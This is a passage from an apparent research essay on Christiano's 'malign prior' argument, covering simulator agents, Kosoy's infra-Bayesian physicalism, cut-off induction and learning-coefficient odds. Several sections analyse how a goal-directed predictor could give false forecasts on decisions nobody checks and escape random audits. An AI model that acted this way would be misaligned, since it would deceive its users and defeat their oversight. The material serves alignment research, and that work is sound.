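Nostalgebraist objected that Christiano's agents could never find anyone using the universal prior, because it is uncomputable. At best they would find people using a computable substitute. The agents' behaviour affects the universal prior, but Christiano's argument does not show that it also affects the substitute.

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons to doubt that it would. First, suppose the agents simulate a learner that is itself running their world. The simulation has to include much more than the copy of them, such as distant galaxies and all the rival programs, so the copy falls further and further behind the original. By the time the simulated learner reads a bit of output, the agents will have produced that bit long ago and can no longer change it. Second, nobody making practical decisions can wait for a program to evolve a civilisation before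 it prints anything, so a practical predictor would favour fast programs. It would give little weight to the agents' world, which is short to describe but extremely slow to run.

One commenter replied that people manipulate selection processes without simulating them. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it. One of them can guess which signals officials will use to decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without simulating the government or the other experts. In the same way, the agents could reason approximately about which data feed important decisions and how the learner assigns weight.

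Nostalgebraist doubted that this approximation is a minor detail. In some physics problems, called singular perturbation problems, a very small effect changes the whole answer. For example, the layer of slowed air next to an aeroplane's wing is thin, but leaving it out of a calculation gives badly wrong values for the forces on the wing. An approximate learner contains programs whose inhabitants approximate it more crudely, those approximations contain still cruder ones, and nobody has worked out where this series leads.

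The commenter thought such regresses were usually harmless. Some chess programs choose moves by simulating the rest of the game, and they play quite well even if they treat the later moves as random. Another participant pointed out that agents who react to a forecast of their own behaviour may have no stable plan except a random one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their message would then be noise. The first commenter answered that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are stable, the agents have still conveyed 99 bits. Both wanted a formal model to settle the matter, but neither had one.

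The adviser example seems to answer the objection about uncomputability well, since influencing a process is generally easier than carrying it out. It does not answer the objection about speed. If every learner the agents can find favours fast programs, they have little reason to spend resources on the universal prior, whatever weight it gives them. The dispute is then about learners with limited running time.

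An earlier critic had argued that the simulations would take more of the agents' resources than the influence was worth, especially with rivals competing for it. Christiano replied that this could not keep the prior benign. If few agents tried, each would gain a great deal, so more would join in until manipulators held most of the weight. However, he thought the resources required could matter when data depend on exact historical detail. To predict such data as well as the intended model does, the agents might need a simulation of history that takes a great deal of computation. If they used less, they would lose weight each time such data arrived, and the universal prior could turn out benign once a learner had updated it on real data.

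Nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If everyone lives in some computable world and tries to work out which one, the would-be manipulators are potential victims too. An agent that expects others to reason as it does is in effect choosing whether everyone, itself included, is manipulated. Since manipulation also uses up resources, all such agents would do better to refrain. Xu's summary describes a similar outcome, in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it or bothers to attack it. Xu noted that this breaks down if the inhabitants of some worlds don't notice the danger. One commenter therefore thought the victims might be naive reasoners, if there are enough of them to be worth manipulating.

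### Predictoria and Adversaria

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Wyeth says he once dismissed the argument because Solomonoff induction seemed to be reasoning properly. On that view, if it gives serious weight to being in a simulation, perhaps we should too, and then nobody is attacking it. Wyeth later came to think the reasoning was flawed because it leaves out something we know. Anything making inferences about our universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised that a reasoner's data come from a place where a reasoner could be. Solomonoff induction does not start from that assumption. Its data could have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs bits to specify a robot's sensors. The hypothesis that the data come from a world whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers could explain why they come from a decision-maker.

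In Wyeth's terms, Predictoria is the universe in which someone uses the universal prior, and Adversaria is another simple universe, whose civilisation wants to influence Predictoria. The Adversarians run many simulations of Predictoria from the viewpoint of important decision-makers, and alter them just after a decision. From inside, the learner cannot distinguish Predictoria from the simulations, so its forecast of what follows a decision has to account for the Adversarians' interventions.

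Wei Dai put this in terms of description length in a reply to an earlier post by Wyeth. If both universes have the same laws of physics, P, the program for the real Predictoria consists of P, its starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. The program for a simulated Predictoria consists of P, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The Adversarians and their computers don't make the program longer, because they develop from the starting conditions.

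Suppose each universe has 10²⁴ planets, and the Adversarians have rebuilt a trillion of theirs as copies of Predictoria's. Picking out the real planet takes about 80 bits, while picking out a copy, no matter which, takes about 40. Unless Adversaria's starting conditions need 40 bits more than Predictoria's, the copies together outweigh the original. Wei Dai adds that the Adversarians can stop each simulation once they have intervened, and use the freed resources to start another from the current state of the real Predictoria. The copies' combined weight therefore need not fall as Predictoria keeps observing nothing unusual.

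Wyeth expects the weight on simulation hypotheses to fall eventually. A simulation hypothesis also has to specify when the intervention comes, so it gets substantial weight only if that moment has a short description. For example, only 1,023 programs are shorter than ten bits, so at most 1,023 moments have descriptions that short, however long history lasts. As these moments pass without an intervention, Predictoria should learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But the required description length grows very slowly with time, so the worry could last for many years, and would be strongest around important decisions.

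The scheme also depends on many conditions in both universes. Intelligent life has to evolve in Adversaria without the program defining intelligence, because a program that could define it might use the same description to find the predictor in Predictoria directly. Life probably has to evolve fairly early too, since a late moment may take many bits to specify. The Adversarians must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in universes they cannot fully predict. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and contain something able to reason about Adversaria.

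Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God's existence based on the surprising fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock. Such reasoning has more weight in Solomonoff induction than it does for people, because Solomonoff induction assigns a low prior probability to receiving a robot's observations. Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

In the comments, one reader suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem, because simulators have no reason to simulate an agent that refuses to give in to them. Another replied that the agent needs a prior before it can model any decision. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like an ordinary belief about what will happen, perhaps that most of the available actions lead to disaster. The agent can refuse a threat it recognises, but this does not help if the threat has already influenced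 its beliefs about the world.

### The same argument without Solomonoff induction

Much of this discussion concerns the details of programs and tapes. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, leaves them out. He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, people ask the oracle whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in to the aliens' demands instead. On an ordinary analysis, war looks better.

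The oracle infers that a simulation containing only itself and its observations would take little compute, so civilisations that wanted to influence oracles could run millions of them for every real crisis. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations, and tries to work out what the simulators want. It judges that the aliens' values are more common across the universes than human ones, so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will make the president look pleased if humanity surrenders. The oracle therefore predicts approval for surrender, without lying or having any goal beyond accurate prediction.

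Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in how the humans used the oracle. First, they overlooked that their own evidence differs from the oracle's. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens can reason that simulators interested only in the oracle would not simulate farmers, so the farmer is probably somewhere more real. The second and more serious mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision controls a billion times as much as each simulated one. The oracle is right that it is almost certainly in a simulation, but anyone who cares about consequences should give the real case a million times the weight of all the simulated ones together, and act on what would happen there.

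Solomonoff induction becomes relevant when the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so comparing them requires some way of weighting them. The universal prior gives more weight to simpler universes and, within each universe, to places that are easier to specify. The simulators therefore need only one simulation, rather than a large number, if they run it at an easily described place in a simple universe.

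This version avoids the objections about output tapes and uncomputability, because the oracle only has to reason about simulators in general terms. It instead assumes that the predictor cares about its own future observations and takes the simulation argument at face value. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the real world for some time, and thinks relying on such an oracle would be dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

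### Kosoy's three ingredients

Vanessa Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in AI safety, when she appeared on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She too thinks that Solomonoff induction is incidental to the argument, and she says explicitly that it could apply to neural networks. In a review of Xu's summary, she named three things that it requires:

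- a bias towards simple explanations;
- hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations and actions, which she calls cartesian;
- enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilisation tend to arise in simple universes, and what they want.

Kosoy explained the role of the second ingredient with a story in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands that world's physics, which gives no hint of a simulation. But it cannot explain why it woke up as the powerful being in the middle of the circle, and not as a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The simulation hypothesis explains this, because simulators would have chosen that viewpoint as the one worth influencing. The hypothesis therefore gains weight, even though it does not help to explain the physics.

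A cartesian hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which connects a description of the physical world to the learner's observations. The bits that Christiano's intended model uses to find the camera and read its sensor specify its bridge rule. Agents who aim at important learners need fewer bits to specify theirs, and Kosoy thinks most of their advantage comes from this.

The third ingredient changes what the learner must be able to compute. Christiano had objected that running a hypothesis much smarter than oneself wastes resources. Kosoy answered that the learner can reason about what the attackers would probably do, much as Matolcsi's oracle does, without running their world. If she is right, a neural network would need to contain only a good general reasoner with a reason to think about simulators, rather than a simulated universe, which no real network could contain.

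*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* instead connects the argument to networks through simulation, observing that agents' ability to make the influence update is also a problem for sufficiently large convolutional networks. These networks apply one small rule at every position of a grid, so with enough layers they can run the Game of Life. Such a network could therefore represent a world with agents, but this leaves open how much weight that setting of its parameters would get. Kosoy's review does not settle this either, as she offered an informal picture and left the formal analysis for later. Her case that the argument applies to neural networks therefore assumes, without establishing, that they have the relevant bias towards simplicity and that what they learn takes the form of cartesian hypotheses.

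One commenter could hardly imagine being 95% sure of any argument of this kind, and asked why a clever AI should believe it if clever people do not. Kosoy replied that people have not worked out the theory, and that they might find the argument persuasive if the theory explained, for instance, the exact values of some physical constants. She also thought that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning, because attackers have no motive to simulate someone like a milkmaid. An AI system could therefore be convinced while its user, reasoning equally well, was not.

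A natural safeguard would be for the system to stop and consult its user whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Kosoy noted that a system that stops at every slight disagreement would never do anything, so it has to ignore hypotheses below some probability threshold. If the malign hypotheses are far more probable than the intended model, the system will ignore the intended model. With a threshold of one in a billion, the safeguard works only if the intended model is within about 30 bits of the malign ones.

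### A proposed remedy

Kosoy proposes removing bridge rules from the hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, sets out a theory in which a hypothesis describes physical states and the results of computations together, from no particular observer's viewpoint. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe is running. The agent locates itself by finding where the universe is running the agent's own program, so no hypothesis gains weight by explaining why the data come from one sensor rather than another. The theory uses infra-Bayesianism, which represents some uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that every program is always running, because the result of a computation such as 2 + 2 is the same whatever the universe does.

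Kosoy claimed only that this removes the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage in bits, which might bring the intended model close enough for a confidence threshold to work. Christiano doubted even that, because agents would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. He thought a solution must judge actions by their consequences for what the user values, without first predicting what the learner will observe. Kosoy replied that her theory does roughly this. She also suspected, but had not proved, that a user and an AI system in the same universe would reach the same beliefs if both followed her theory.

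*Some problems with making induction benign* raises a difficulty for all remedies of this kind. Alien civilisations could build improved inductors of their own and feed them the same data that the user's inductor receives. An inductor that correctly locates its program in the universe would then find it running in many places, most of them under alien control.

Kosoy's theory has its own problem, a monotonicity principle under which, roughly, an agent can never regard running an additional computation as making things worse. Human preferences don't follow this principle, since most people would object to a detailed simulation of someone in agony. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and reported little progress on the theory's open problems, though the theory remained her best guess about how a reasoner should treat itself as part of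 the world.

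## Finite capacity: induction over programs with bounded length and running time

Christiano's agents need a great deal of time, because life has to evolve in their world before anyone can think about other universes. Solomonoff induction lets programs run for any length of time, but any learner that people could build would have to limit their running time. The obvious response to the argument is therefore to limit the programs and see whether the problem goes away.

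### Cut-off induction

Bushnaq defined such a learner, called cut-off induction, in the 2025 post that also bounds the error of Bayesian networks. Every string of exactly N bits is a program for a universal machine, and all have the same prior probability. The machine has limited memory and stops after T steps, or earlier if it runs out of memory. For each data point, it copies the input into memory and runs the program, and the learner reads the output as the probability that the label is 1. The learner averages these probabilities over all programs and updates the programs' weights by Bayes' rule when it sees the label. Every program stops, so a computer could in principle carry out this induction, although it would have to run 2^N programs for up to T steps each.

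The flat prior favours simple programs because they have more equivalent versions. It follows, as before, that the learner's total expected log loss exceeds that of any program in the class by at most that program's description length. This bound holds after any number of data points, even if new inputs do not resemble earlier ones.

However, the true source of the data may take too long to run to be in the class. Bushnaq therefore compares the learner with an efficient predictor, a program that approximates the source within the limits on length and running time. Suppose the task is to predict whether it will rain tomorrow, and even a perfect forecaster would lose 0.5 bits a day because the weather is partly random. An efficient predictor 1,000 bits long loses 0.6 bits a day. Over 100,000 days, cut-off induction loses at most 61,000 bits, made up of the predictor's 60,000-bit loss and its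 1,000-bit length. The perfect forecaster would lose 50,000 bits, so cut-off induction loses at most 11,000 more. Of that gap, 10,000 bits come from the approximation, and this part grows with every forecast.

Bushnaq does not know why efficient predictors exist for so many practical problems, but suspects it is related to how well much of the world lends itself to abstraction. Some sources have no efficient predictor. As in Putnam's proof, a source could compute the learner's prediction each time and produce the label to which the learner assigns lower probability. Doing this directly takes about 2^N·T steps, far more than any program in the class is allowed. The bound is no help if every program in the class predicts the source badly.

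The choice of machine still matters. Translating a program to run on another machine makes it longer and slower and makes it use more memory, so the bound carries over only if the second machine has looser limits.

### Programs that no longer fit

A finite limit changes little if it is large enough. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post noted that a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt could still include universes with clever agents. If T were 10^200, for example, a civilisation in a simple grid world might have enough time to evolve, spread and write its messages.

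Such civilisations are very unlikely to fit within any limit that a real computer could meet. Bushnaq's set-up is also harder for them than the one in Christiano's argument, where a program runs once and the world inside it carries on from one printed bit to the next. In cut-off induction, the machine restarts the program for every data point, so a civilisation would have to evolve again within T steps for each prediction.

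The same limit excludes the literal version of the intended model. A commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that our universe is an extremely inefficient computation, so a time limit will usually rule it out as a hypothesis. The programs that remain are not scientific hypotheses in the usual sense. Bushnaq did not see this as a problem, since scientists rarely run exact simulations either, and most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. The commenter replied that scientists who compare two theories count only the complexity of the theories, not that of the approximations they use to work out the consequences.

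The cut-off at T steps removes the shortest way to specify the agents, but it also makes the intended model longer. The equations for the movement of air fit on a page, whereas a working weather model has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, much of it approximations. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis needs only the equations, the starting conditions and directions for finding the data, because it has unlimited time to compute the rest. In cut-off induction, it also has to contain the approximations or derive them within T steps.

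### Storage and computation

A program's length limits what it can store, and its running time limits what it can compute. Christiano's agents need very little storage but an enormous amount of computation. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates that specifying a world with agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes.

Large neural networks are the other way round, with many bits of parameters and relatively few operations per prediction. *Kimi K3*, the specification of a language model from Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion are active at a time, because the network uses just 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, or about 45 trillion bits. Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so predicting a token takes about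 200 billion operations, not counting the extra work of looking back over a long text.

That is enough storage for more than five billion copies of the description of Xu's largest world, so the description is short enough to include. But K3 uses only 200 billion operations for a token. Life appeared on Earth about four billion years ago, and a program that simulated its history since then with just one operation per second for the whole planet would need about 600,000 times as many operations.

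The Game of Life takes much less computation to simulate, but a pattern can grow by one cell per tick in every direction, so the program may have to update a growing area. Starting from the 8×8 box that Xu guesses would be enough for intelligent life, and allowing ten operations to update each cell, 200 billion operations are enough to simulate about 2,500 ticks. A language model can compute for longer by writing out intermediate steps. If K3 filled its context window of a million tokens this way, it would have a million times as many operations but could simulate only about a hundred times as many ticks, because the work grows with the cube of the number of ticks. There are shortcuts for simulating patterns that repeat, but there would probably be few in a world active enough for evolution. Nobody knows how long intelligent life would take to evolve in the Game of Life, but 250,000 ticks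 is very unlikely to be enough.

### Programs that still fit

K3 also shows what is possible within these limits. Kimi reports that K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks. In another test, the model built a simulation of a walking human and kept revising the controller until the figure, which at first collapsed within seconds, could walk for 11 seconds. When changing the reward did not improve the arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator to find out why. K3.1 Pro can therefore plan, experiment and correct its own mistakes, and producing it did not require simulating a world in which it evolved. These results do not settle whether it has goals in the sense that Christiano's argument needs.

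Kosoy's version of the argument needs only a predictor that can reason about what simulators would probably want. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* asked whether an abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens, in which case a penalty on running time would exclude it too.

It need not always do so. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post imagined a contest to find the volume of a pyramid, in which each contestant receives different measurements and knows what kind of measurements the others have. A good geometer can work out which rivals will find the exact volume and which can only give upper and lower limits, without modelling anyone's thoughts. The example assumes that all contestants are perfect at geometry, so there are no mistakes to predict. Working out the values of an unknown civilisation is much harder,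 and a program with little time might manage only a vague guess. That guess could still shift the program's predictions, but it would be much less useful than the detailed knowledge that Christiano's agents get from simulating the user.

A program can also be an agent itself, with a reasoning procedure and a goal written into it. Christiano's agents take few bits to specify because evolution produces them. Under a time limit, the program has to contain its reasoning ability or a way to acquire it quickly, so it would probably be far longer than Xu's estimate for a world. Nobody knows how short such a program could be. The intended model is also longer under a time limit, so it is hard to say which of the two would be shorter.

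Bushnaq and the commenter under Wyeth's post disagreed about a related case, in which one of the programs is itself an inductor (a program that learns from data). Bushnaq argued that a general inductor running some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The commenter replied that if the world is even moderately complex, describing it could easily take more bits than describing many kinds of inductor.

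Both can be right, depending on the inductor's prior. Suppose the input includes all the earlier data, so that a program can learn from them. Writing down a certain efficient predictor directly takes 10 million bits. A 100,000-bit program contains an inductor that can learn the same predictor, but it predicts worse while it is learning. If its prior suits the data no better than the flat prior over programs does, it could lose 10 million bits while learning, which together with its length puts it 100,000 bits behind the directly written predictor. If its prior suits the data better and it loses only 9 million bits, it ends up 900,000 bits ahead. An inductor inside the class therefore wins if its prior saves more bits than the inductor takes to write down. It also has to learn within T steps, so it cannot repeat the search over all 2^N programs.

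An inductor with a better prior and no goals would be an improvement. But the data support an inductor with goals just as much, provided that it predicts as well and its program is at least as short.

### How many false predictions the bound allows

The commenter also wanted a learner to generalise well, to avoid predictions that affect their own outcome, and to have no goals of its own. Bushnaq thought the error bound was enough to ensure this. The commenter replied that such bounds were asymptotic or held only on average, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how they could rule out goal-directed predictors. Bushnaq responded that the bound covers the learner's total error over all data points, but granted that the guarantee assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas programs on a real computer might try to interfere with the hardware. The commenter already knew the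 bound, and answered that a goal-directed predictor satisfies it comfortably because its total error is also low.

Bushnaq was right that the bound is not merely asymptotic, but the bound does not rule out goal-directed predictors. Suppose a malign program holds 99.9% of the posterior weight and the intended model holds the other 0.1%. If the malign program assigns probability zero to what happens next and the intended model assigns it probability one, the learner assigns it a probability of one in a thousand and loses about 10 bits. If the intended model takes 8 million bits to describe, which is Xu's rough figure for the information in the learner's observations, the bound allows about 800,000 such losses. For an intended model as large as K3's weights, it would allow more than four trillion.

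These figures are upper limits, and a learner would probably fall far short of them. A program that assigns zero probability to what actually happens loses all its weight, so each of the 800,000 false predictions would have to come from a different program, and each program would need 99.9% of the remaining weight when it made its false prediction. The learner would presumably lose most of the 8 million bits through ordinary learning about the world.

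A single program can deviate more than once if it is never completely certain. With 99.9% of the weight, it leads the intended model by about 10 bits. If it gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand, it loses that lead and the two are level. It can deviate as strongly again once it has regained the lead by predicting better than the intended model. In Solomonoff induction, no program can predict better in expectation than the intended model when that model is the true source. In cut-off induction, the intended model is only an approximation, so another program may predict consistently better.

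In the rain example, the efficient predictor loses 0.6 bits a day. Suppose a goal-directed program loses only 0.59 when it predicts honestly. It gains 10 bits over the efficient predictor every 1,000 days, so it could make about 100 false predictions of this strength in 100,000 days and keep its weight. It could continue at the same rate forever without violating the bound, because the bound includes the efficient predictor's loss, which also grows every day.

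The user has better protection if some honest program in the class predicts as well as the goal-directed one does when it is being honest. The most likely candidate is a program with the same reasoning ability whose only aim is to predict accurately. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits longer than the goal-directed one. The goal-directed program loses 10 bits relative to it each time the user observes a false prediction, so the honest program catches up after about 100 false predictions. The number of false predictions the user observes therefore depends on how many extra bits are needed to specify an equally capable honest program, which could be far fewer than 8 million. Nobody has proved that such a program exists in every case, but it is hard to see why a goal other than accuracy would make a program better at forecasting rain.

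None of this applies to predictions whose outcomes nobody observes. There is no label to update on, so a program could make a million false predictions and keep its weight relative to an equally capable honest program.

An agent may also be able to keep the user from observing the outcome. Suppose a user asks how each of two plans would turn out and carries out the one with the better forecast. If the agent recommends a bad plan, the user will find out when the plan fails, though perhaps too late. But if the agent wrongly warns against a good plan, the user chooses the other one and never learns that the warning was false. The user could test a random 1% of the rejected plans. An agent that gave 100 false warnings would then have a 37% chance of escaping detection, but one that needed only one would have a 99% chance. Random testing therefore works much better against frequent manipulation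 than against an agent that waits for one decision that matters.

### Room for a better reasoner

The participant who had pointed out that finite priors can include agents also argued that a malign hypothesis has to use a more efficient algorithm than the learner that contains it. If the learner already made the best possible use of its computing power, no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives, so no agent could take over. Most learning algorithms that people build are not that efficient, so they may find better algorithms among their own hypotheses.

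Nostalgebraist had raised the same issue from the agent's side. If one candidate in a search can reason about the whole search well enough to steer it, the rest of the search seems unnecessary, because one could ask that candidate for the answer. Nostalgebraist allowed that steering a search might take less power than carrying it out, and thought the whole argument depended on whether this gap exists. The other participant thought such gaps were very common, since most problems have many algorithms that differ widely in efficiency.

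Cut-off induction runs 2^N programs, so each one gets a 2^(−N) share of the computation. Even if N were only 100, a program that predicted as well as the whole learner would use less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of the learner's computing power. Any learner that finds a good program by searching through programs is far less efficient than the program it finds. The efficiency argument therefore gives no reason to trust cut-off induction, even though its limits on program length and running time exclude Christiano's civilisations.

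The argument would be more reassuring for a learner that made nearly the best possible use of its computing power, but even then it would show only that an agent could not predict better than the alternatives. If the agent predicted equally well, its weight would depend on the prior, and it could still choose an unchecked decision on which to lie. The extra computation needed to decide when to lie would not count against the agent, because cut-off induction does not penalise running time below the limit. Speed priors do penalise it, and *Malign Prior Arguments* lists a post on a similar question about minimal circuits, the smallest circuits that can do a given task.

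### Applying the four requirements

The limits on length and running time determine whether the class includes a predictor that works through a goal-directed reasoner. With 1,000 bits and a million steps, the class may not include one. With K3's storage and computation, a capable general reasoner would fit, and there is no obvious reason it could not have goals. The program would have to reason directly, because a simulated civilisation would take too long to evolve.

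The cut-off makes the reasoner's posterior weight harder to estimate. Xu's bit count no longer applies, because the program has to contain the reasoning ability, and the intended model has also grown by an unknown amount. The influence update, which gives the agents most of their advantage in the original argument, also becomes less reliable. Christiano's agents could examine other universes to find out which data are used in important decisions, but a program limited to T steps has to rely on general knowledge that it contains or can derive quickly, and that knowledge takes up bits too.

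Recognising unchecked decisions also becomes harder, because the machine restarts the program each time and the program can use only its own N bits and the current input. If the input is a bare list of temperatures, it may contain no sign that anything depends on the answer. A long document about the user's plans could make it obvious which predictions matter and which ones nobody will check. The program can notice this without simulating the user, so the time limit gives little protection when the input is informative.

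The cut-off weakens Christiano's argument most in its account of motive. In the original version, evolution produces agents who want resources, and some of them come to care about other universes. A program that contains a reasoner but no history of evolution must get its goal from somewhere else. Wanting to influence the user and wanting to predict accurately both take bits to specify, and nobody has shown that the first takes fewer. A general reasoner might instead conclude, like Matolcsi's oracle, that it is probably in a simulation and should predict whatever the simulators would show it. It would then make false predictions while aiming only at accuracy, and a limit on running time would prevent this only if it left too little time for that reasoning.

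## The learning coefficient and what a Bayesian network posterior favours

In Bayesian learning on network weights, volumes of weight space take the place of program lengths. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how these volumes determine the network posterior when there are many training examples. His formula gives the odds between any two solutions a network could learn, including a benign one and a malign one.

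### Volume near a solution

Take a weight setting w* at which the average log loss on the training distribution has a local minimum. The excess loss of a nearby setting is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings with an excess loss below ε. This volume shrinks as ε does, and the learning coefficient λ describes how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ through the law

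V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. Halving a small ε then divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to specify the solution twice as accurately.

If a network has a single weight w and its excess loss is w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸, the first interval is 0.0002 wide and the second is 0.02 wide. A weight that has no effect on the loss can take any value at any tolerance, so it adds nothing to λ.

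Daniel Murfet explained on the AXRP podcast (*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that when the loss is a sum of squares, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of squares. If a model has ten weights and its loss is a sum of eight squares, two weights can change without affecting the loss, and λ is 4. In classical statistics every weight matters, so a model with d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change with little or no effect on the loss, so their λ is smaller than d/2.

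Weights can also interact. Lau and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to w₁²·w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4, rather than the 3/4 given by adding the two exponents' contributions. λ is lower because the loss is small whenever either weight is small, so much more of the weight space has low loss.

The one-unit network described earlier, which computes b·max(0, a·x) for positive x, shows that λ depends on what the network has to learn. If the correct output is always zero, half of the possible settings in the square are exactly right. They stay within the tolerance ε however small it gets, so λ is 0. If the correct output is 0.1·x, the product of a and b has to be close to 0.1. With squared error as the loss, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

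### The free energy of a region

After n examples, Bayes' rule has multiplied the density of a setting with excess loss k by about e^(−nk) relative to w*. Settings with excess loss far above 1/n therefore keep almost no weight, while those below 1/n lose little. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ).

Multiplying this volume by the probability that w* gives to the data, and taking the negative logarithm, gives a quantity called the free energy of the region around w*. Watanabe proved that for large n it is

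F = n·L + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows,

where L is the average loss of w* on the n examples. The logarithms are natural, so the units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A region with a lower free energy has more posterior probability. If A and B are two solutions, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is approximately

n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

The log n arises because weights are real numbers. If the loss depends quadratically on a weight, a learner with n examples can distinguish values of that weight about 1/√n apart. Specifying the weight to that precision takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million examples. This number grows with n, whereas a program of fixed length needs no more bits as data are added.

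This also changes the learner's total error. Murfet told Filan that a Bayesian network's expected excess loss on a new example is about λ/n. The total over n examples is then about λ log n. If λ is 100, that is about 1,400 nats after a million examples, and each tenfold increase in the data adds another 230. Solomonoff induction's total excess loss, by contrast, never exceeds the description length of the true source. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) proves a matching result for data compression. If the model can represent the true source exactly, there is a code based on the model whose length exceeds the best possible by λ log n, to leading order.

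### Two solutions with the same training loss

When two solutions have the same loss, the first term in the odds disappears, and the odds increasingly favour the solution with the lower λ as n grows. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied such a case by training transformers, the kind of network used for language models, to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, and another accepts it if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about strings outside it such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

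Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the λ of each rule. The examples whose effects on the two rules differed most were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers. They then changed how often such strings appeared and trained new networks, and the share of networks that learned each rule shifted in the predicted direction. The composition of the training data can therefore influence which of two rules a network learns, even when both fit the data perfectly. The experiment used ordinary training, so it also relied on the assumption that training tends to find what the posterior favours.

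Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, in *You Are What You Eat*. They compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has slightly lower loss. The posterior favours the simple solution until n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. They think such cases are likely because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that gets most training examples right could need fewer effective parameters.

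Neither paper applies the formula to an internal reasoner of the kind Christiano's argument needs, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a benign and a malign solution have equal loss, and the benign one's λ is lower by 2. After a million examples, the odds in its favour are about a million squared, or 10¹². A 40-bit gap in program length would give about the same odds in Solomonoff induction. That gap stays at 40 bits however much data the learner sees, whereas the odds from λ grow to 10¹⁸ after a billion examples, equivalent to a 60-bit gap.

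The same growth would favour the malign solution if that solution had the lower λ. Nobody has computed λ for a network that contains a goal-directed reasoner, so we don't even know which solution has the lower λ.

As n grows, a small difference in loss eventually matters more than any fixed difference in λ, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term grows only as log n. Suppose the malign solution's λ is higher by 10, but its loss is lower by 0.0001 nats per example. The two differences balance when 0.0001·n = 10·log n, at about 1.4 million examples.

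| Examples | Odds for a benign solution with equal loss and λ lower by 2 | Odds for a malign solution with λ higher by 10 and loss lower by 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10⁸ to 1 | 1 to 10⁴⁰ |
| 1 million | 10¹² to 1 | 1 to 10¹⁷ |
| 2 million | 4 × 10¹² to 1 | 10²⁴ to 1 |
| 100 million | 10¹⁶ to 1 | 10⁴²⁶³ to 1 |

Language models have far more data than this. A trillion tokens divided into chunks of 2,048 makes about 490 million examples. With that many examples, an advantage of 0.0001 nats per chunk, or about a twenty-millionth of a nat per token, offsets a gap of about 2,400 in λ. Given enough data, the geometry of weight space therefore doesn't protect against an internal reasoner that predicts even slightly better than the alternatives.

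If the network can also represent an honest reasoner with the same ability, the two reasoners have equal loss, and which one the posterior favours depends on the learning coefficient λ and on the terms that do not grow with n.

### What λ leaves out

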